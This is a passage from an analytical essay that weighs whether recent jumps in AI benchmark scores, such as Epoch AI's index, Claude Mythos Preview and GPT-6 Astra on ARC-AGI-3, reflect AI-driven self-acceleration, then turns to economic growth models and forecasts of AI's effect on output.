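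AI could also gain a new kind of ability, one that earlier models lacked entirely. This is hard to establish, because a model that always failed may have been close to succeeding. A fair test would give the older models many attempts, partial credit and the same tools as the new model. If they still do no better than guessing, the ability is probably new.

Finally, the jump may be an artefact of measurement. The score may have moved because somebody changed the questions, the scoring or the software around the model. Running the old model under the new conditions would check for this, but people often don't do it.

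### How smooth progress can look sudden

Statisticians often measure ability in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). If a model's ability on a test rises by exactly one unit every quarter, its odds of success multiply by about 2.7 each quarter.

| Quarter | Log-odds | Score | Gain in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −3 | 5% | |
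| 1 | −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |

The underlying ability rose at the same rate throughout, though someone who saw only the scores would think that progress took off in the second quarter and stalled in the sixth. Gains in the score had to slow down because it can't go above 100%.

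Long tasks exaggerate the effect. If a task has 20 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes only 12% of such tasks (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times). At 95% per step it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. A user could reasonably call the 99% model a breakthrough, even though accuracy per step rose only from 90% to 99%. Real agents can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, so weaker models can finish more tasks than these figures suggest. A model that makes a mistake on 10% of steps but fixes half of them does as well as one that is right 95% of the time.

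The ECI largely avoids the first problem because it estimates the underlying ability, but its units still depend on the statistical model. *General capability*, an essay on this problem, compares it to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. Stretching the top of the scale could make a straight line curve upwards without changing how the AI models rank. An acceleration is therefore more convincing if it also appears on a scale whose units mean something by themselves, such as the length of task an AI model can do.

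### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about sudden abilities well before anyone thought AI was speeding up AI research. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lacked it and large ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. In one of their examples, two- and three-digit arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then did much better.

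Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases involved two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. If a sum has a five-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right 60% of the time gets the whole answer right 8% of the time. Raising its accuracy on each digit to 95% raises its accuracy on the whole answer to 77%. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit, the improvement looked smooth. They also made image models seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly.

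Wei replied that people want the exact answer to a sum, so an all-or-nothing score can be the right one. That is a fair point about when a model becomes useful, but it doesn't help us decide whether progress inside the model was sudden.

Later research found some changes that the choice of scoring doesn't explain. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain threshold, even with smooth scoring. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had already found, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), that small models acquire a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns during a short stretch of training. Sudden changes do seem to happen inside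 models, though many of the early examples were weaker evidence of this than they looked. In all of these cases, people were training ordinary models without help from AI systems acting as researchers.

### Faster progress since 2024

The best evidence for a trend break comes from the ECI. Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept only the 17 that scored higher than every earlier model. It fitted two straight lines that met at a break, tried 5,000 dates for the break, and found that 8 April 2024 left the smallest errors. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

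Two lines nearly always fit data better than one because they are more flexible, so Epoch AI used two standard measures that penalise a model for extra parameters. Both favoured two lines, by factors of 13.5 and 5.7. Epoch AI then repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamplings of the 17 points, and two lines did better about 90% of the time on one measure and 80% on the other. This is good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence about when or by how much, since the 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

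That whole interval falls before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which Epoch AI associates with the acceleration. This could be because the fit requires the two lines to meet. Suppose scores rise by 6 points a year until September 2024, jump by 4 points when reasoning models arrive, and then rise by 14 points a year. Two lines that meet can't include a jump, so the fit has to start the steeper line early. If the new line is extended backwards, it crosses the old one in March 2024, six months before the actual change.

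In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. Some of the curves could include a step. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the next six months, and then repeated the test with more data. The separate line for reasoning models described earlier fit best overall, but several curves that keep getting steeper also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. The same data could fit either a one-off change of slope or continuing acceleration.

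WeirdML is the only one of the four measures on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, giving them five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories haven't focused on training models to work under such restrictions. It might also have missed an acceleration, because it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. Still, the other three measures mostly test mathematics and programming, so progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

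In more recent data, progress appears to have sped up once and then held steady. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The best score rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini, the first reasoning model on its list, to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In an intelligence explosion, the slope would have kept rising over those 21 months.

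Reasoning training may not explain the whole break either. Among non-reasoning models, the best score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, then by 10 points in the next 11 months. GPT-4 started far ahead of its rivals, so the following year could have looked slow because the others were catching up. GPT-4's score is also very uncertain. METR has a similar worry about Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because its growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate is 18 points a year instead of 15, a year with 29 points is a speed-up of 1.6 times instead of 1.9.

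The index also changes between editions. Llama 3-70B, a model from 2024, scored 119.1 in one edition and 122.6 in a later one. Epoch AI announced in *Our latest work* that it had moved the index to a new statistical method in November 2026. Anyone looking for a break should calculate every score with the same edition, or a revision could be mistaken for progress.

### When models outgrow the tasks

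METR's time horizons also started growing faster in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold (every 7.6 months) before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. A laboratory can multiply a small share tenfold without buying many chips, but once reinforcement learning is half of the total, spending on it can't grow much faster than the total does. A real trend break can therefore last for two years and still end when reinforcement learning can no longer be scaled up so quickly.

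Time horizon estimates are least reliable for the newest models, where a break in the trend would first appear. METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured how long people took on just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Adding longer tasks still lowered the upper end of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

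Whether a model appears to have made a jump can also depend on the success rate used to measure it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5's horizon was four hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, which could look like a jump, but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models had achieved.

A gap as wide as this makes the 50% horizon very sensitive. METR's fitted curve gives the log-odds of success as

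β × ln(horizon / task length)

where β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A success rate of 80% is 1.39 in log-odds, and 289 minutes is 10.7 times 27, so β is 1.39 / ln(10.7), or about 0.59. If the model then improved by one log-odds unit on every task, its 50% horizon would grow by a factor of e^(1/0.59), about 5.5. With a β of 1, the same improvement would multiply the horizon by only 2.7. Part of a sudden rise in the horizon can come from the shape of the curve.

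### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the best-known recent case of a model that seemed to arrive early. It scored well above the trend line for earlier models on Anthropic's AECI, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* drew attention to the size of the gap.

The eight-month figure comes from the steepest slope that Anthropic published. Anthropic fitted two lines to its models' scores and tried three places for the break between them. Depending on the break, the later slope was 1.86 to 4.28 times the earlier one. Two months had passed since Claude Opus 4.6, and two months at 4.28 times the old pace equals 8.6 months of ordinary progress. But the steepest slope covers only those two months and has only one new model, at the end. On Anthropic's chart, the score rose about eight points, from about 153 to about 161. At the old rate of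 15.7 points a year, that is closer to six months of progress.

The slope also depends on when Anthropic chose to announce the model. Eight points in two months is a rate of 48 points a year. If Anthropic had waited another two months, the same score would have implied a rate of 24 points a year.

A fairer measure is how far Mythos Preview was above the old trend. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put it 5.8 points above a line that rose by 13.6 points a year, so it arrived about five months earlier than the trend implied. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only one point above the line.

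A bigger training run could explain this. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. If a doubling of training compute adds 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate for the public index, a run only 2.4 times bigger than the trend predicted would account for all 5.8 points. But Anthropic hasn't published the size of the run. METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the whole year's acceleration. One run could still have been unusually large, but that is a weaker explanation for later models.

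Anthropic says its greatest source of uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks. It used hundreds, mostly internal, and a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy to measure the model precisely. Todd suspects that Anthropic's selection favours coding and agentic work, and reports outside estimates that put the model at about 161 on the public index, on the industry's trend. These estimates suggest that Mythos Preview was a jump for Anthropic but not for the industry, though they aren't an independent test because they only convert Anthropic's scores to the public scale.

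Epoch AI's scores for later public models support this. Anthropic's best score rose at about 11 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, and at about 23 from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5. The rate for the industry's best model barely changed. Anthropic was three points behind Google's best model in November 2025 and narrowly in the lead by June 2026. Each score is uncertain by a few points, so these rates are rough, but they are consistent with Anthropic catching up.

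Chance probably played a part as well, since one model is very little evidence of a trend. Todd proposed a test. If Mythos Preview really represented six months of progress in two months, its time horizon at 80% success should be about six hours. Naam reports that METR's estimate was about three hours. Opus 4.6 had managed about one hour, so on Todd's scale the new model represented nearly four months of progress in two months, which put it ahead of schedule by nearly two months instead of four.

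Anthropic didn't think that AI had caused the jump. It interviewed the people responsible and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the models available at the time. It calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public. In the first weeks of internal use, staff had credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were smaller or different than staff had thought, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

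METR's later evidence from newer internal models suggests that Mythos Preview was an early point on a steeper trend. But nobody could have known that in April, and Opus 4.7 was evidence against it.

Mythos Preview may also have gained a new kind of hacking ability. Opus 4.6 had turned security flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded far more often. It was also the first model to complete one outside tester's simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert more than ten hours. Yet on CyberGym, a benchmark that asks models to reproduce known flaws in real software, the score rose only from 67% to 83%, or about 0.9 in log-odds. That modest improvement could easily have been enough to make longer attacks succeed, since every step in them has to work. Opus 4.6's two successes also show that it already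 had the ability, though it was very unreliable.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game, but when the test came out in March 2026 the best AI model scored 0.5%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's new model on the same day in September, 62.7% and 99.9%.

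The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can see of its earlier attempts. The foundation uses its Standard harness for every company's models and treats the score from that harness, 62.7%, as the one to compare with others. The 99.9% comes from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it can take into account at one time. A long game can produce more history than is practical to keep in full, and a model that loses track of what it learned 50 moves ago may have to learn it again. Good software for saving and condensing the history can therefore help a great deal.

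Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and the best score on the Standard harness rose by 32.5 points over the next six weeks. Comparing 30.2% with 99.9% gives a gain of 70 points, but the higher score did not come from the Standard harness. In log-odds, the best score rose by about 4.5 units in the four months to July and by 1.4 in the next six weeks, or roughly one unit a month in both periods. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results can be explained without a sudden acceleration.

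Changing the harness, the software around the model, moved Astra's score by more than six log-odds units, about as much as all the new models since March had. This comparison somewhat overstates the harness's effect because log-odds are extremely sensitive near 100%. A score of 99% instead of 99.9% would have reduced the difference to about four units. Even so, much of the apparent jump came from the harness.

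The 99.9% score is still real, since a customer who uses Astra with OpenAI's software gets the benefit of both and may care little which one produced the result. But rival models might also do much better with software designed for them, so the higher score can't show how far Astra is ahead. OpenAI says Astra saturates the test, while the foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

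Astra's 62.7% might still reflect a new ability to learn unfamiliar games. The best test would be to give the models from March the better harness. If they still scored close to zero, the new ability would probably be in the model, while a high score would mean that the earlier models had lacked a good way to keep notes.

### Research mathematics in 14 months

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and later solved the one problem that no AI had managed, and that Epoch AI then declared the test saturated.

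The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath and published a corrected set in June 2026, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43. Correcting a test can raise scores even if the models haven't changed, because a right answer gets no credit when the answer key is wrong.

This effect is too small to explain the rise. Suppose that 42% of the original Tier 4 problems, or 21 of the 50, were too flawed for any correct solution to score. The best early model's 5% score on all 50 problems would then be equivalent to about 9% on the 29 sound ones. A rise from 9% to 97.6% is still enormous, though with those flaws the original test could never have shown a score that high.

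However, the rise could have been smooth. Going from 5% to 97.6% is a gain of about 6.7 units in log-odds, or 1.4 a quarter, only a little faster than the steady one unit a quarter in the earlier example. The start and end scores alone can't show whether the rise was smooth or sudden. And because models now solve everything in the set, new scores on it can't show whether progress speeds up from here.

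Solving open problems is a better candidate for a new kind of ability. Every Tier 4 problem already has a known answer, but OpenAI says its model solved a problem that nobody had solved before, the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. It seems unlikely that older models could have solved it with the same number of agents and the same amount of time, given how few Tier 4 problems they could solve. The change wasn't entirely sudden, though, because Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had improved the best known answers to some open mathematical problems in 2025.

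The ability is also narrow. Naam expects superhuman AI in fields where results are easy to check, like chess and formal mathematics, and thinks it already exists in some of them. He points out that the same models still need far more training data than people do and fail at tasks that people find easy.

### Why a jump isn't proof of self-improvement

The table applies the four tests to each case.

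| Case | Level above trend | Trend break | New kind of ability | Artefact of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI since 2024 | Yes, reasoning models started several points higher | Yes, and the new slope held until at least June 2026 | A single score can't show this | Unlikely, since three of four measures agree |
| Mythos Preview on the AECI | Yes, by about five months | Not from this model alone, though later ones suggest it | Possibly in hacking, but Opus 4.6 had occasional successes | Partly, because the size depends on the benchmarks |
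| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Unknown, because the test is too new | Unknown | Possible, but nobody has shown that older models would fail with better software | Yes, for the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Not shown by the start and end scores | Not shown, and a steady rise would fit | Plausible for open problems, less clear for the test itself | A small part at most |

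The ECI has the clearest trend break, but people probably caused much of it by developing reasoning training, with much less help from AI than they get now. So another doubling of the pace wouldn't prove that AI caused it.

The other kinds of jump have ordinary explanations too. A company can put one model above the trend by paying for a bigger training run. Years of steady improvement can produce a new ability once models become reliable enough to finish a long task. Training on problems with checkable answers can make a model much better at mathematics, whether or not AI helped to write the training code.

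Anthropic points out that any AI help reflected in the slope leading up to Mythos Preview could only have come from earlier models. If Mythos Preview speeds up research, the effect should appear in its successors. An impressive new model is therefore not evidence that it has started a feedback loop itself. At most, its capabilities are evidence that earlier models helped develop it.

Self-improvement could also happen without any jump. Suppose ideas have become harder to find, and people working without AI would now raise scores by only 10 points a year instead of 15. If AI makes the laboratory's progress 1.5 times as fast, scores keep rising by 15 points a year. The chart shows the same straight line as before, although AI now accounts for a third of the progress.

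## Whether faster AI would reach economic output

However quickly AI improves, it raises economic output only when people use it to produce more. Some growth models predict that output would then grow explosively, because they assume AI lets the economy manufacture labour. Today firms can build more factories without being able to manufacture the workers to run them. If machines have a weight of one third in production and people two thirds, doubling the machines alone raises output by only about 26%, while doubling both doubles output.

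*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that economic growth would speed up if AI could do people's jobs. The economy could then spend part of its output on more AI workers as well as more machines, so it would no longer run short of labour as it expanded. A bigger economy would also do more research, and everyone can use a new idea at once. Doubling the workers and machines would therefore eventually more than double output. But the paper also says that economists who credit growth mainly to good institutions should be less confident that more workers would have this effect.

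### From research to production

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones ask separately what happens if AI takes over the production of goods and if it takes over research.

If AI and robots did all the work of producing goods, output would be A × K. K is the stock of capital, including AI, and A is how much each unit of it produces in a year. Output then grows at

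g + s × A − δ

where g is the growth rate of A, s is the share of output that the economy invests, and δ (delta) is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose A starts at 0.4 and grows by 2% a year, the economy invests 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out. Growth starts at 5%. After 35 years A has doubled and growth is 13%, and after 70 years it is 29%. Growth keeps accelerating even though AI does no research at all.

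If AI instead does all the research while people still make the goods, output can approach infinity at a fixed date, because better technology produces more capital, which does more research. This happens only if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. In the earlier notation, with no duplicated effort (λ = 1), β must be below 1, which is equivalent to r being above 1.

AI might not have to do everything. If one kind of work can substitute for another fairly easily (an elasticity of exactly 1), growth explodes when

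x / ((1 − p) × β) > 1

where x is the share of research that AI does and p is the share of production. A 1% improvement in technology lets the economy build up 1/(1 − p)% more capital, because part of the extra output goes into machines that produce more output. That capital raises research effort by x/(1 − p)%. Growth accelerates if this outweighs β, the percentage by which the same improvement slows further research. (One step of the original proof was wrong, but the economist Philip Trammell supplied a correct one.)

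The table shows how much of the research AI would have to do.

| Share of production AI does | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 70% | Impossible |
| 60% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 90% | 5% | 10% | 20% |

If new ideas quickly become harder to find, even fully automated research isn't enough to raise growth dramatically while people still do most of the production. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion from their review of such models. If machines could do all production work, including making more machines, growth would rise dramatically even without automated research. Wages could rise or fall, because workers would get a much smaller share of a much larger output.

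Critics reject the assumption of easy substitution, and Aghion and colleagues themselves treat a lower elasticity of substitution as the natural case. In that case, AI has to take over every task before growth can explode, and a one-time increase in the automation of research usually raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. However, growth can settle at a higher rate if AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, because the same number of researchers then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

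They also consider a superintelligence that improves itself without limit at mental work. If production still needs physical work, such an AI would add only modestly to output unless it could also invent much better ways of doing the physical work. Physics may prevent that in some cases. Power plants, for example, face firm limits on their efficiency. They made modest gains between 1943 and 2016 while computers became about 100 billion times as fast, doubling in speed roughly every two years, and economic growth didn't accelerate.

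### AI that pays for more AI

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic simulation that anyone can run online. Each year the simulated economy divides its output between consumption, ordinary machinery, chips, and research into better hardware and software. The chips and research provide effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Bigger training runs let AI do more kinds of work, and the rest of the compute runs "digital workers" that do this work. The extra output pays for more chips and research.

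The share of tasks AI can do rises with the logarithm of training compute, but nobody knows how much more effective compute AI would need to do them all. Suppose AI starts with none of the tasks and effective compute grows tenfold a year. If AI needs a million times more effective compute, each tenfold increase adds about 17% of the tasks, and full automation takes six years. If it needs only a thousand times more, each tenfold increase adds a third of the tasks, and full automation takes three years.

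The simulation also makes fast construction expensive, so the economy can't respond to a breakthrough by building everything at once. With one plausible setting, machinery costs 1.5 times the normal price when the stock doubles in a year, and 5.5 times when the economy builds nine times the existing stock in a year.

Once AI does nearly all the work, output grows roughly in line with the stock of machines and AI, and growth can stay far above its historical rate. Epoch AI leaves any effect of AI on total factor productivity out of its model to keep the mathematics manageable. In the model, AI therefore doesn't help discover drugs or materials, which Epoch AI says could make the results too conservative. AI doesn't directly do AI research in the model either, so it speeds up software progress only by growing the economy, which then spends more on software.

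Other assumptions make the results too optimistic. The most disputed is that AI eventually does every task. Users can make the simulated investors uncertain about this, but full automation still arrives. The simulation also assumes that a single planner invests for everyone's benefit, whereas real companies capture only part of the benefit of their research and would invest less. It doesn't distinguish mental tasks from physical ones or allow for a shortage of training data. *GATE* is useful for showing which assumptions lead to explosive growth, but it is weak evidence that growth will be explosive.

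### Feedback between software and chips

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes feedback between different fields of research. Better software helps researchers design better chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research in every field. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a simpler version of the condition, that every dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

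In one simulation, AI does all software research and only 5% of the research in other fields, and output still becomes infinite within six years. A simplified example shows how such a small share could matter. Suppose r is 0.8 for software, so progress would fade if it relied on software alone. For chips, the historical record discussed earlier implies an r of about five. If the amount of AI research doubles, software doubles 0.8 times. AI does 5% of chip research, so chips double about 0.25 times (5% of five). Together, better software and chips let the economy run 2^1.05 times as many AI researchers, which is slightly more than the initial doubling, so each round is a little bigger than the last.

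This example ignores the compute needed for experiments and the years it takes to build a chip factory. It also assumes that chip research will respond as well to AI as it did to people. If r for chips were three instead of five, the total would be 0.95 and progress would fade again.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Jones would question that condition, because weak links hold growth back when some tasks remain hard to automate. The simulation also assumes that recent trends in AI progress continue. But it weakens one sceptical argument, because a software loop too weak to sustain itself could still set off faster growth with a little help from other fields.

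### What economists expect from rapid progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey in which academic economists said what they would forecast if AI progressed very quickly. The survey also included AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records, and the public. It ran between October 2025 and February 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026), before most of this year's evidence of acceleration appeared.

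The survey described three scenarios for 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). With moderate progress, it can run semi-autonomous research laboratories. With rapid progress, it reduces years of research to months or days, outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. Economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. In a similar survey, the blogger at Bayesian Investor gave 3%, 48% and 49%.

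The median respondent in each group expected growth of 2.5% a year, somewhat above the official forecasts. If AI progresses rapidly, the experts forecast 3.5% growth by 2050, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). They also expected only 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in that scenario, which means roughly ten million fewer jobs. Economists thought job retraining could return about 2.8 million people to the labour force, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey.

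If an extra percentage point of growth started at once, the economy would be about 26% larger after 24 years than it would otherwise have been. That is still a small effect for the AI progress the survey described. At 3.5% annual growth, output doubles in 20 years. By the weak-link formula, AI would double output by becoming vastly productive at half of all tasks, even if nothing else improved. The experts must therefore expect firms to take decades to use what AI can already do in 2030, or expect large parts of the economy to remain out of its reach. Some may also have found the rapid scenario too strange to take literally.

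Only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts came from differences between the three worlds. The rest came from disagreement and uncertainty about what the economy would do in each. Suppose the average forecasts were 2% growth with slow AI progress, 2.5% with moderate progress and 3.5% with rapid progress, and that the probabilities economists gave the three worlds are right. The forecasts would have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 2.12 percentage points before anyone knew how fast AI would progress, and learning which world came true would reduce it only to about 2.07.

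The surveyed economists think the speed of AI progress matters much less than how the economy responds to it. The survey is good evidence of what they believe but weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because its fastest scenario specifies only a level of AI ability in 2030 and does not require progress to keep accelerating afterwards.

### When AI becomes good enough to use

Both sides have reason to heed Noah Smith's point that a technology has little effect until it pays for itself. He notes in Noahpinion that other technologies haven't turned smooth improvement into smooth growth, though it's easy to write down a model in which AI does.

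Suppose a customer's call costs a company $5 if a person handles it and 50 cents if AI does, plus $20 to repair the damage whenever the AI fails. AI is cheaper only if it fails on fewer than 22.5% of calls. Cutting failures from 40% to 25% would be impressive in a laboratory but would save the company nothing. Cutting them from 25% to 5% would save it $3.50 a call, and eliminating them entirely would save only another dollar.

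Suppose each of 100 industries adds 0.1% to national output when AI crosses that industry's threshold. If AI crosses four thresholds a year, annual growth is 0.4 percentage points higher. If it crosses 40 in two years, growth is two points higher in both years and then falls back unless more industries follow. Such a jump could happen without an intelligence explosion, because many industries might need about the same level of reliability. And an intelligence explosion might do little for growth if the remaining industries still need robots or a regulator's permission.

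### Money moves faster than productivity

The clearest economic effect so far is on investment. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. That $315 billion increase is about 1% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy. Some of the money goes to foreign projects and imported equipment, so the increase adds less than 1% to US output. But construction counts towards output as soon as it happens, even if AI never makes anyone more productive.

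Revenue has also grown quickly. Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, rose 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Some of that acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold. Suppose one company has $20 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold each year, while another has $5 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth rate changes.

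Anthropic's revenue growth did speed up in early 2026, when revenue tripled in three months. By the end of July the company was taking in more than $65 billion a year, according to a single source quoted by Reuters, and The Business Times put OpenAI above $40 billion in August. Together that is about 0.35% of the US economy, though many of the customers are abroad. If the total kept growing 3.2-fold a year, the slowest of Todd's rates, it would reach about $3.4 trillion in three years, more than a tenth of today's US economy. Unless revenue growth slows sharply before then, AI will become obvious in the national accounts. Even then, output would rise by less than the revenue if customers spent less on other things.

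Adoption is slower. The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, it would take more than four and a half years to reach half of all firms. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

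Flat profits are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is already raising productivity across the economy. But AI could still be useful to these companies without raising their profits. Competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, and companies often pay for new systems before they benefit from them.

### How extra code gets lost on the way to users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

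Amdahl's law can explain the first loss. If developers code 2.8 times as fast but finish products only 1.3 times as fast, the law implies that coding was about 36% of the work of making a release before the speedup. The rest might be deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what breaks. On these figures, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%.

The second loss happens after release. People have only so much time to try new software, so more programs may just compete for the same users. AI could also make it easier to release programs that few people want. On the other hand, downloads may only be lagging behind releases, or the extra code may be improving programs that people already have. But if users gain nothing, output hasn't risen in any useful sense, even if developers write more code.

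An AI laboratory avoids much of the second loss because it uses the tools it builds. When Claude writes a tool that speeds up training, Anthropic doesn't have to persuade other people to download it. The first loss still applies. If Anthropic's research depended on coding as much as these releases do, eight times as much code would make research only about 46% faster, rather than the doubling or more that Kwa calculates. AI could therefore speed up AI research considerably before other businesses notice much difference.

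### The forecasts most at risk

Over the next few years, investment forecasts are the most exposed to error, and they could prove too low or too high. A laboratory that believes its research is about to accelerate will want more chips immediately. If the acceleration fades, it can cancel next year's orders almost as quickly. If the four companies' spending fell from $725 billion back to $410 billion, that would remove as much demand as the boom added.

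Forecasts of energy demand come next, because data centres need power for as long as they run. Epoch AI put the largest one in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, which is about 8.3 terawatt-hours a year if it runs around the clock. Better software reduces the energy needed for each task, but it can also make chips worth running for many more tasks. Todd reports that the price of computing power had been falling by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% over four months in early 2026. He estimates that a chip renting for $2 an hour can run about ten AI workers as able as GPT-5. If AI became as good as a remote office worker, he thinks the rent could approach $50 an hour, which would give companies a strong reason to build every data centre they could find power for.

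Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, although they saw no widespread displacement. A forecast of total employment could therefore stay accurate for years while a forecast for junior programmers failed. Total employment is at greater risk if AI becomes useful in many office jobs at once, because workers can't all retrain at the same time.

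GDP forecasts for the next few years are safer, because output responds slowly to anything except the investment boom. Over decades, they could be wrong by far more than any of the other forecasts. After 25 years, the economy would be 1.6 times its present size at CBO's rate of 1.8% a year, 2.4 times at the 3.5% that experts expect with rapid AI progress, and about 21 times at the 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Faster AI research makes the higher figures more likely mainly if it leads to AI that can do the work that now limits output, much of which is physical.

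## Observations that would tell self-acceleration from ordinary progress

If a company's AI models start improving twice as fast, AI may be speeding up its research. But a chart of their progress could look the same if the company had bought more chips, hired more people, or finally got a training method to work after years of trying. It could also look the same if the company's benchmarks had come to favour the things its models do well.

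To tell self-acceleration from ordinary progress, a forecaster has to check whether progress has sped up by more than the extra people and chips can explain, and whether the unexplained part keeps growing from one generation of models to the next. The second check is needed because a one-time boost from AI can also produce an unexplained gain, though not one that keeps growing.

### Accounting for people and chips

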